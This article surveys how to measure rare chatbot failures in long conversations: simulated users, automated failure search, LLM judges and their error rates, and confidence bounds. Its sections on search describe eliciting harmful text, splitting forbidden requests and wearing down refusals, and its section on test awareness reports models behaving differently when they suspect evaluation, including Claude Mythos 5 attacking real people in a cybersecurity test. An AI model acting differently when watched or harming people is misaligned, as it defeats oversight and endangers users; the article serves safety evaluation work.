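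The researchers combined their measures into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulated user resembles real people. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, so a simulator that looks good in one setting may do badly in another. The researchers also rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the ways it differed from people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

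Having a language model rate how realistic the simulated users seem is not a good check. When Gholami and colleagues tried this, the simulated users scored 0.851 out of 1 and the reference conversations 0.772. They attribute the difference partly to the simulated conversations being longer and partly to the judge giving higher scores to cooperative, wordy users, and they don't take it as proof that the simulators were more human.

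*SimulatorArena* (2025) describes tests with real users as the gold standard but is more optimistic about simulators, concluding that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute. This conclusion is easier to defend for comparing models than for estimating failure rates. If simulated users are easier to handle than real ones by about the same amount for every model, the best model still ranks first, but all the measured failure rates are too low.

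A simulator could bias the measured rate of serious failures in either direction. It may give in too easily, or it may follow its instructions and remain delusional when a real person would have listened to the model. Neither comparison with people included users in a crisis, so nobody can yet correct a measured rate for these errors.

### Paid testers

Paid testers are real people, but they are usually acting. The 451 people in the customer-service study came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. In a typical task, they played a customer who wanted a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. They could get annoyed with the agent, but its failures didn't disrupt any real travel plans.

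Long conversations also make human testing expensive. If each turn takes one minute, 10,000 conversations of 100 turns would take almost 17,000 hours. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, this testing would cost $250,000 and would turn up a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations only about once. Researchers also could not ethically recruit people to see whether a chatbot makes them delusional.

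People are more useful for checking a cheaper method. The customer-service study recommends comparing models broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Tested lengths and real lengths

Most tests are much shorter than the conversations that have caused the most concern.

| Conversations | Length in turns |
|---|---|
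| Simulated users of Liu, Yun and colleagues | 4 to 10 |
| Distressed users of Aquilina and colleagues | 16 |
| Spiral-Bench | 20 |
| Scripts of Ye and colleagues | 12 to 76 |
| Persistent harmful users of Salmani and Lewis | 51 |
| The invented history of Lee | 116 |
| Some groups of severe cases on Claude.ai | 100 to 200 |

Allan Brooks's million-word exchange with ChatGPT was probably longer than any of these.

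Public logs contain mostly short conversations. Even after Liu, Yun and colleagues removed the shortest ones, the rest averaged seven turns, though they had also cut turns that strayed from the main task. The median conversation in the logs of people harmed by chatbots was no longer than that, but a few were far longer. A tester who matches only the typical length will therefore leave out the very long conversations, and would do better to deliberately include some conversations of 10, 50 and 200 turns.

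The processing a test requires grows faster than the number of turns, because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds *L* tokens, the model processes roughly *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. At 500 tokens a turn, that is 27,500 tokens for 10 turns and about 2.5 million for 100, or about 92 times as many. Software that stores its earlier calculations can avoid much of this processing.

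### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as an objective, a series of user messages *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with the model's replies *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, and a rubric *r* that equals 1 if the replies show the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. The search looks for a distribution of messages, *D*(*x*), that makes *r* = 1 likely. The paper divides search methods into three families by how they use the model under test, which it calls the target.

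Prior-knowledge methods never query the target model. They include published benchmarks, as well as tests that another model writes from a description of the objective.

Offline methods learn from the target's replies to unrelated messages. The researchers collected the target's replies to 140,000 WildChat conversations and trained a small model to predict the message that produced a given reply. They could then give the small model a reply they hoped to see and have it suggest a message that might produce it.

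Online methods learn from the target's replies to the search's own messages. A small model writes a batch of messages, the target replies, and the rubric scores each result. Training then makes a message more or less likely according to its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch. Messages that worked better than the rest become more common, and the cycle repeats. In the version for several turns, the small model writes a message, receives the target's reply and writes another before the rubric scores the exchange.

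The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows each method's success rate, averaged across the models. For the online method, it uses the better of two versions for each model, one with one new message and one with two.

| Method | Target withdraws a correct answer | Target violates a stated preference | Target writes harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published static tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
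| Tests written by a model | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Online | 45.1% | 19.3% | 77.0% |

The online search needed a few thousand queries for each task. The offline method needed 10 to 100 times as much data, but a tester can reuse its results for other objectives, so it might need less data overall if the tester has more than 100 objectives.

The results for withdrawn answers are a good argument against relying on old tests, because four of the five models had become better at the published tests without losing the weakness. They passed almost all of the static tests, which came out in February 2024, but the search still made them withdraw correct answers in 21% to 52% of attempts.

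On stated preferences, however, the static tests found more failures than the search in three of the five models. There were only 20 of these tests, so a single test can shift the failure rate by 5 percentage points, but the result doesn't support the paper's summary that static tests find few failures or none.

It is also unclear whether the method would work in long conversations. The success rate for harmful text fell from 77% with one new message to 35% with two. In a separate experiment with up to three messages, success and efficiency fell as the number of messages grew. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer exchanges make it harder to identify during training which message led to the success. A search over 100 turns would involve far more messages.

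### Why a found failure is not a rate

A successful search proves that the model can fail. The search's success rate can differ from the failure rate in real use, because the search may not produce each message as often as people send it.

A search can find a message that makes the model fail, but it doesn't measure how often such messages occur in real conversations. Suppose the message makes the model fail half the time. If such a message occurs in 1 of 10 million real conversations, it causes one failure per 20 million conversations. If it occurs in 1 of 1,000, it causes one failure per 2,000, which is an emergency.

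An online search also tends to settle on one kind of message that causes failures, so the number of failures it finds is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the model has. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the model is safe, because a better search might have found some.

To turn search results into a rate, testers need to know how much more often the search produces each kind of conversation than real users do. They can then use importance sampling to correct for the difference. Testers can also choose a distribution themselves, for example by sampling paths through a graph of related queries, but the resulting rate applies to conversations sampled from that graph, not to those of real users.

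### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

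Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. The effect on a measured rate depends on how much the behaviour changes. If *a* is the share of test conversations in which suspicion affects the model, *f*ₛ its failure rate when suspicious and *f*ₙ its failure rate otherwise, then:

measured rate = *a* *f*ₛ + (1 − *a*) *f*ₙ

Suppose, as an extreme case, that suspicion affected the model in all of the 96%. If it normally failed in 1 of 1,000 conversations but in only 1 of 100,000 when suspicious, the measured rate would be about 1 in 20,000. If real users never made it suspicious, the test would understate the failure rate by a factor of 20. Running more of the same conversations wouldn't correct the estimate, because they would all have the same bias.

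There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong user called cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

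Believing that it is in a simulation could make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. When they recreated the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that is more reckless when it thinks nobody can be hurt would fail more often in tests than in real use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

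How easily a model can recognize a test depends partly on where the conversations come from. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replays. Most evaluations seemed to be recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The comparison didn't include simulated users in long personal conversations, but if a simulated user writes 300 polite words every turn and never makes a typo, a model might well identify the conversation as a test by turn 30.

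Testers could measure the bias by running each conversation with and without these clues and comparing how often the model fails. If the failure rates differ, the version without clues is probably closer to real use, although the model may still treat it as a test.

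## Judging long transcripts when failures are rare

Once testers have collected the conversations, someone has to decide which ones contain failures. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about eight working years to read 100,000 of them, so a language model usually does the reading. Its mistakes matter much more here than on an ordinary benchmark, because they can easily outnumber the real failures.

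### From a definition to a rule

Two people who agree that a model shouldn't affirm delusions may still disagree about whether a particular transcript shows it doing so. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote several pages of instructions for their judge, with examples at each of the four severity levels. In a moderate example, a user hears clicking and thinks a neighbour is spying on him through his television. The model replies that this is "absolutely possible" and tells him to unplug the television. In a severe example, the model spends more than 40 messages agreeing that a user's husband may be poisoning her, and urges her to leave at once without checking.

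To find the boundaries between levels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview one of them. The model generated cases for the researcher to rate until it judged the boundary clear. The instructions also list things that don't count, such as fiction the user knows is fiction, wrong calculations, and explanations of what conspiracy theorists believe. Without these exclusions, a judge might flag a novelist for writing about a stalker.

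The judge has to consider the cumulative effect of the conversation. A user who asks "are you sure?" and then accepts an even bolder claim has not really pushed back. The instructions also suggest considering how often bad exchanges occur. One every 5 to 10 messages is clearly a problem, while one every 20 or more generally isn't a pattern, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. For example, five confirmations of a delusion in 200 messages may be enough to count as a pattern, even though that is only one in every 40 messages.

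Even with this guidance, Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the same level as a human rater in only 74% of 350 ratings from 50 conversations.

Much of the disagreement between labellers comes from middle categories. For *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of users who say they plan to treat themselves, two physicians labelled 1,200 replies as safe, unsafe or "leaky". They disagreed on 94, and 69 of those disagreements involved the leaky category. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a conversation contained any unsafe reply. Model judges are also less accurate on cases where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts was 93% accurate when all five human annotators agreed, but about 76% accurate when only two of the five supported the winning label. A yes-or-no question with a sharp boundary is therefore usually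 better than a scale for measuring a rate.

Some fields can define severity by measurable facts. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) puts a skipped magnesium dose in the highest of four harm levels if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL. This makes the ratings consistent, although no clinician reviewed the levels. There is no comparable measurement for how badly a chatbot has misled someone.

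### One reply or the whole conversation

A judge can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in what it reads. Ghafouri showed this by copying correct records of an AI agent working with simulated hospital files and planting one error in each copy, which produced 416 faulty records. In some, the agent skipped a required laboratory check but gave the same final answer. Six judges given only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and did no better than chance at telling them from faulty ones with the same answer. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged these faulty records 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals, and the false alarm rate fell to about 7%.

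More information did not always help. Adding the agent's own reasoning reduced the gap from 68 to 59 points for errors that changed the final answer, perhaps because a confident explanation made a wrong figure look right.

In a chat, the missing evidence is often something the user wrote earlier. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* lists ten ways earlier turns can change whether a reply is safe. For example, "it" may refer back to something dangerous, or a person may have withdrawn consent. In an everyday example from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a customer ordering coffee through a chatbot in Singapore asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply cannot detect the problem.

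The judging rule also needs a category for each kind of failure. In 100 of these ordering conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check that decides whether the chatbot passes caught none. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice, and the automatic check never used those scores. The check therefore missed the defects because the system was badly designed, not because of the limits of model judges.

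### Risk that accumulates across turns

Mishra and colleagues tried to measure how much seeing the whole conversation helps a judge when every turn looks acceptable. They generated 600 risky eight-turn conversations and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic. In a third of the risky conversations, the user split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. In another third, the user gradually wore down the model's refusals. In the rest, the user collected facts that together could identify or expose someone.

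The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen risky conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scoring each conversation by its highest single-turn score gave an AUROC of 0.55, while having GPT-4o-mini read the full transcript gave 1.00.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the single-turn score measured only how far the topic had moved from the start, not whether a reply was harmful. It scored 0.99 on split requests, 1.00 on worn-down refusals and 0.00 on collected facts. The zero means it ranked every pair the wrong way round, which suggests a quirk in how the researchers built those conversations. The definition of a pattern-only failure is still sound, but these results don't show how often a good filter that checks each reply for harm would miss one.

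A perfect score on generated conversations doesn't guarantee a good score on other conversations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored 0.996 on a larger generated set but only 0.695 at separating 750 attacks written by people from 222 ordinary chats. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997 on those same attacks and chats.

A detector can also rank conversations well but have a badly chosen threshold. Mishra and colleagues trained their own detectors and first set the thresholds to catch 90% of risky generated conversations, but two versions then flagged 80% and 100% of ordinary chats. After the researchers reset the thresholds using 1,000 ordinary chats, one version caught every risky conversation in the generated test set and had no false alarms on the ordinary chats, but these were the same chats they had used to choose its threshold. Even zero false alarms in 1,000 new chats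 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 300 false alarms in 100,000 conversations.

### When the transcript is too long for the judge

A judge given the whole conversation can also miss harmful content because of the length. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers and found that they caught steadily less unsafe content as the input grew, while their accuracy on safe content stayed flat. This happened mainly because the surrounding text diluted the harmful passage. Splitting the text into chunks helped.

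Judging a transcript in chunks also has drawbacks. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) points out that judging a text one sentence at a time takes many more model calls and ignores how harmful content interacts with the surrounding text. Each extra judgement also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless 100-turn conversations.

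A judge's errors can distort any comparison between short and long conversations. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures in 10-turn conversations and 45% in 100-turn ones. If the true failure rate doubles between those lengths, the detected rate stays the same. A judge that scores each reply separately could make the failure rate appear to rise with length even when the true rate is constant, because longer conversations have more replies that it could wrongly flag.

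A reasonable compromise is to judge overlapping chunks first, then give a second judge the suspicious passages along with the whole transcript. Runs of flags deserve more weight than isolated ones. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found that signs of psychological risk tended to recur in the next reply, and that different signs appeared together 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their separate rates would predict. Some of this clustering may come from the detector repeating the same mistake on similar text. A single reply with a recipe for poison is still a failure, even if the rest of the conversation is harmless.

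### Why most flags can be wrong

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. Suppose 1 in 1,300 conversations contains a serious failure, which is roughly the rate of severe reality distortion on Claude.ai. In 100,000 conversations, about 77 are failures and 99,923 are not. A judge with 90% sensitivity flags about 69 of the failures, and its specificity determines how many harmless conversations it flags along with them.

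| Specificity | Real failures flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Share of all conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 999 | 6% | 1.07% |
| 99.9% | 69 | 100 | 41% | 0.17% |
| 99.99% | 69 | 10 | 87% | 0.08% |

Reporting the first judge's flags as failures would overstate the true rate of 0.077% by a factor of 14. Raising the judge's sensitivity to 100% would find only eight more failures and would barely change the share of flags that are correct.

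*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a sample of content every day. If 0.1% of what people view breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags wrong. Pinterest's team therefore writes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. Its experts typically find that the false alarms are borderline material rather than innocent posts.

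Many studies report only how often a judge agrees with people, which is nearly useless when failures are rare. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual check on 269 of 300 safety decisions (89.7%). At a failure rate of 1 in 1,300, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 99.9% of the time.

*TAF-MED* gives enough detail to calculate how often GPT-4o missed failures and how often it raised false alarms. GPT-4o flagged 264 of 400 conversations as containing an unsafe reply, physicians flagged 282, and the two agreed on 93.5% of the conversations. Measured against the physicians' judgments, GPT-4o therefore missed 22 failures and raised 4 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of about 97%. That is good enough for a test in which most conversations fail. But the same specificity would produce about 3,400 false alarms in 100,000 mostly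 harmless conversations, although ordinary chats are probably easier to judge than ones about self-treatment.

### Correcting the flagged share

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let *θ* be the true failure rate. The flagged share consists of the failures that the judge catches and the harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

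Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and derived for model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first judge in the table, this is (0.01069 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which recovers the true rate of about 0.077%.

The correction works well for common problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a related method on 2,977 UK police incident logs. A model flagged evidence of mental ill health in 29.4% of them, and correcting for its errors lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4% to 26.7%.

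When failures are rare, the formula is extremely sensitive to errors in the judge's assumed specificity. Suppose the tester believes the specificity is 99%, but it is really 98.95%. The flagged share rises to 1.118%, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.133%, more than 70% too high. If the specificity is really 99.1% and the tester still assumes 99%, the formula gives a negative rate. The tester is subtracting about 1,000 expected false alarms from the total number of flags to find fewer than 100 failures, so a small percentage error in the expected false alarms can greatly change the estimated number of failures.

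Measuring specificity precisely enough would take people about as much work as reading the whole test. To know a specificity of about 99% to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would have to label roughly 150,000 harmless transcripts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the result. Write *p* for the flagged share among *n* judged transcripts, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. If people have labelled *m*₁ real failures and *m*₀ harmless transcripts to check the judge, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

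[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

When failures are rare, *θ*² is tiny, so the sensitivity term almost disappears but the specificity term remains. With 5,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the 95% interval in the example runs from zero to about 0.4%, and that upper end is five times the true rate. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the human labels unequally between failures and harmless cases to shorten the interval. For rare failures, almost all the labels should go to harmless cases.

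The labelled transcripts must also resemble the ones in the test. Lee and colleagues' correction works even if failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both. A judge might make almost no mistakes on coding questions but many on conversations about jealous partners. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when the calibration data are representative. It also warns against assuming that a judge has 100% sensitivity because it caught every failure in a small sample.

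Using the same judge for two models doesn't make its errors cancel, since one model's style may be harder to judge. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports differences of 2, 7 and −17 percentage points between test conditions. If each condition's rate could be wrong by five points, only the direction of the largest difference was certain.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that standard, even the rate measured by the judge with 99.9% specificity needs correcting. If a judge flags nothing, as in the coffee-ordering test, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many failures there are.

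### Screening and human review

A cheap model can screen out most harmless conversations before a more careful judge reads the rest. Suppose the screen sends the judge 95% of failures and 5% of harmless conversations. Of the 100,000 conversations, the judge then receives 73 failures and about 5,000 harmless conversations. If it has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it flags 69 failures and 50 harmless conversations, so 58% of its flags are correct.

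This assumes that the second judge doesn't repeat the screen's mistakes. Both could easily flag a realistic short story about paranoia as a failure. If the second judge's specificity is only 90% on the conversations the screen flagged, it raises 500 false alarms and only 12% of its flags are right. Testers should therefore measure its specificity on those harder conversations.

The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used on Claude.ai flagged 110,233 of about 1.5 million conversations, or 7%. To estimate how many cases it missed, they ran both it and Opus on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screening model flagged 22% of these, so rated conversations clearly differed from ordinary ones, and the miss rate may have differed too. Because the researchers compared the screening model with Opus rather than with people, the estimate also leaves out anything that both models missed.

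Having people review every flag is much more effective than correcting for specificity. With the single judge at 99% specificity, they would need to read about 1,070 transcripts, which would take 180 hours at ten minutes each. After discarding the false alarms, they would have 69 confirmed failures. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 77 failures in total. If the sensitivity were actually 85%, that estimate would be only about 6% too low, whereas a much smaller error in specificity inflated the earlier estimate by more than 70%.

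Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 3% of the 999 false alarms, they would add about 30 false failures to the 69 real ones. Pinterest checks its judge against the majority vote of three people and sends disputed cases to experts. In one batch of coffee orders, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute every problem the first had found, and only 85 of the 147 problems remained.

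### Finding what the judge missed

Human review of flagged transcripts can't find the eight failures that the judge didn't flag. The usual remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but a sample of 1,000 would have only about an 8% chance of containing any of them. Even if all 1,000 were harmless, the remaining transcripts could plausibly contain as many as 300 missed failures. An audit of this size can therefore detect a judge that misses a very large number of failures, but it can't confirm that a judge has 90% sensitivity.

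Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by concentrating on suspicious transcripts. Dobi and colleagues sample content with high risk scores more often, give everything else at least a small chance of selection, and weight each item by the inverse of its selection probability. For example, auditors could read 500 of the 5,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest risk scores and 500 of the other 94,000. Each failure found in the first group would count as 10, and each one found in the second as about 188. This is efficient if the risk scores are good, but if they aren't, a single failure found in the second group can more than triple the estimated total.

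Planting failures, as Ghafouri did, gives testers as many positive cases as they need to measure sensitivity. Her 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, also let testers check whether a judge is just reacting to signs of editing. But planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, especially when the real failure builds up over 80 turns and the planted one is a single outrageous reply. Planting is still a good way to test the effect of length, because a tester can put the same bad reply at turn 5, 50 or 150 of otherwise harmless conversations and see how often the judge finds it.

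## How many test conversations are enough

A model that seriously fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without a serious failure. A tester who finds no serious failures in 3,000 conversations therefore can't conclude that the model never fails, but can conclude that high failure rates are implausible. A short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

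### When no conversation fails

Let *p* be the true conversation-level failure rate and *n* the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

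*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Conversations, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 3 in the formula comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 conversations without a failure. The formula assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*.

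The 95% describes the testing method rather than any particular model. If testers ran 3,000 conversations with each of many models that fail 1 time in 1,000, about 5% of those models would pass by showing no failures. The chance that a model that passed has this failure rate depends on how common such models were before testing.

Good models often fail this test too. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 is three times better than the test requires, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true failure rate would need to be about 1 in 58,000. Testers should therefore decide in advance what to do if they find one or two failures.

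### When some conversations fail

The usual method for this case is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Suppose *k* of *n* conversations fail. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur with the same probability. With 3 failures in 3,000 conversations, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000, but the interval runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

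A tester who needs only an upper bound can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that end, which gives 3/*n* again when *k* is zero. The table uses this one-sided bound.

| Failures found | Upper bound from 3,000 conversations | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 290 | 10,500 |
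| 10 | 1 in 180 | 17,000 |

These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of conversations beforehand. A tester might instead run 3,000, find one failure, and continue to 4,700 in the hope of finding no more. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that two-stage test 7.7% of the time, not 5%.

After developers retrain a language model to fix a failure, they should restart the count of clean conversations from zero, because retraining to remove one behaviour can change many others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn against counting earlier failure-free runs towards a repaired version of safety-critical software, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one. They see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

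### Choosing a target rate

The number of test conversations needed depends on how low the failure rate has to be. The operator can set a target rate by dividing the number of failures it can tolerate in a given period by the amount of use in that period.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a company that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so the target is about 3 failures per billion requests, which they round to 10⁻⁹. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the system meets the unrounded target would take about 950 million clean requests, or three years of traffic. In general, to show that failures happen at most once per period on average, a tester needs three periods' worth of clean use.

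If each conversation contains 20 requests, the company handles about 16 million conversations a year and needs 47 million test conversations without a failure. A small service with 1,000 conversations a day and the same tolerance of one failure a year needs about 1.1 million. At an illustrative 10 cents per simulated conversation, the tests would cost the company $4.7 million and the small service $110,000. One failure a year is an average, so for a 95% chance of a year without a failure, the rate would have to be about 20 times lower.

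Emde and colleagues don't try to reach 10⁻⁹ by testing. In their method, a general model proposes a response, and a small "guide" model that has learned only from text on the permitted subject computes how likely it would be to write the same response. The system rejects any response that is far likelier under the general model than under the guide, and gives up after *T* rejections. The probability of any particular response *y* is then at most

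2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

where *N* is the length of the response, *k* sets how strict the comparison is, and *G*(*y*) is the guide's probability. The guide never receives the user's message, so no jailbreak can change *G*(*y*).

However, this limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, not their combined probability. The same dangerous instructions can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so even if each wording has a probability below 10⁻⁹, the total may not be small. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the total. The method also needs a narrow subject, such as health advice, which a general chatbot doesn't have.

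### Similar conversations count for less

Tests with simulated users often break the assumption that conversations are independent. A tester may write 300 personas, each an invented user with a history and a problem, and run ten conversations with each. If the model agrees in one conversation that a persona's wife is poisoning him, it is more likely to agree in his other nine.

Let *m* be the number of conversations per persona and *ρ* the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same persona. For rare failures, *ρ* is roughly the chance that one conversation fails given that another with the same persona has failed. The correlation increases the variance of the measured failure rate by a factor of

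1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten conversations per persona and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 3,000 conversations then provide as much information as about 811 independent ones, so finding no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 270, rather than 1 in 1,000.

This correction is cautious because it assumes roughly the worst pattern of clustering that a correlation of 0.3 allows. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model of such clustering, the same clean result would support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 430.

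Adding personas helps much more than adding conversations with each one. At a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 conversations split evenly among 30 personas would be worth about 98 independent conversations, and the bound would be 1 in 33. One persona can never be worth more than 3.3 independent conversations (1/*ρ*), however many conversations the tester runs with it.

A test that finds no failures gives no information about *ρ*. Testers can estimate it from milder, more common failures in the same conversations, although severe failures may cluster differently. Conversations can also resemble each other because they share a scenario template or because one model plays every persona. Writing more personas won't remove that similarity.

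### Random conversations from a graph of queries

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to conversations with a hostile user. They call their method C3LLM and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It puts bounds on

Pr[at least one of the *n* replies reveals the harmful target]

for a conversation drawn at random from a distribution that the tester has defined.

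The researchers took 68 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote less harmful questions about related people or books, which gave 100 queries per request. A request about explosives, for example, might lead to questions about Alfred Nobel's work. The researchers then built a graph that connects two queries if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical.

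Each conversation consists of five queries, which Wang and colleagues choose in one of four ways. The first method picks queries at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak to each. The second follows a path along the graph's lines, and the third follows a path that has to end near the harmful request. The fourth adapts to the model's replies, tending to move closer to the harmful request after an answer and further away after a refusal. GPT-4o judges every reply, and a conversation fails if any of its five replies reveals the target.

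The table shows median 95% intervals, in percent, for some of these combinations.

| Model | Weapons, path to harmful end | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, path to harmful end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5 | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 2.8–20.5 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5–24.3 | 8.6–31.4 | 30.9–59.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5–45.7 | 37.4–66.3 | 43.2–71.8 |
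| Mistral Large | 43.2–71.8 | 65.2–89.2 | 53.3–80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9–50.8 | 72.1–93.5 | 54.3–81.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, with a lower bound above 70%. Testing only single questions would have missed much of this risk. For Mistral Large on cybercrime, 151 of 160 combinations of request and method had a lower bound more than 5 percentage points above the failure rate on single questions.

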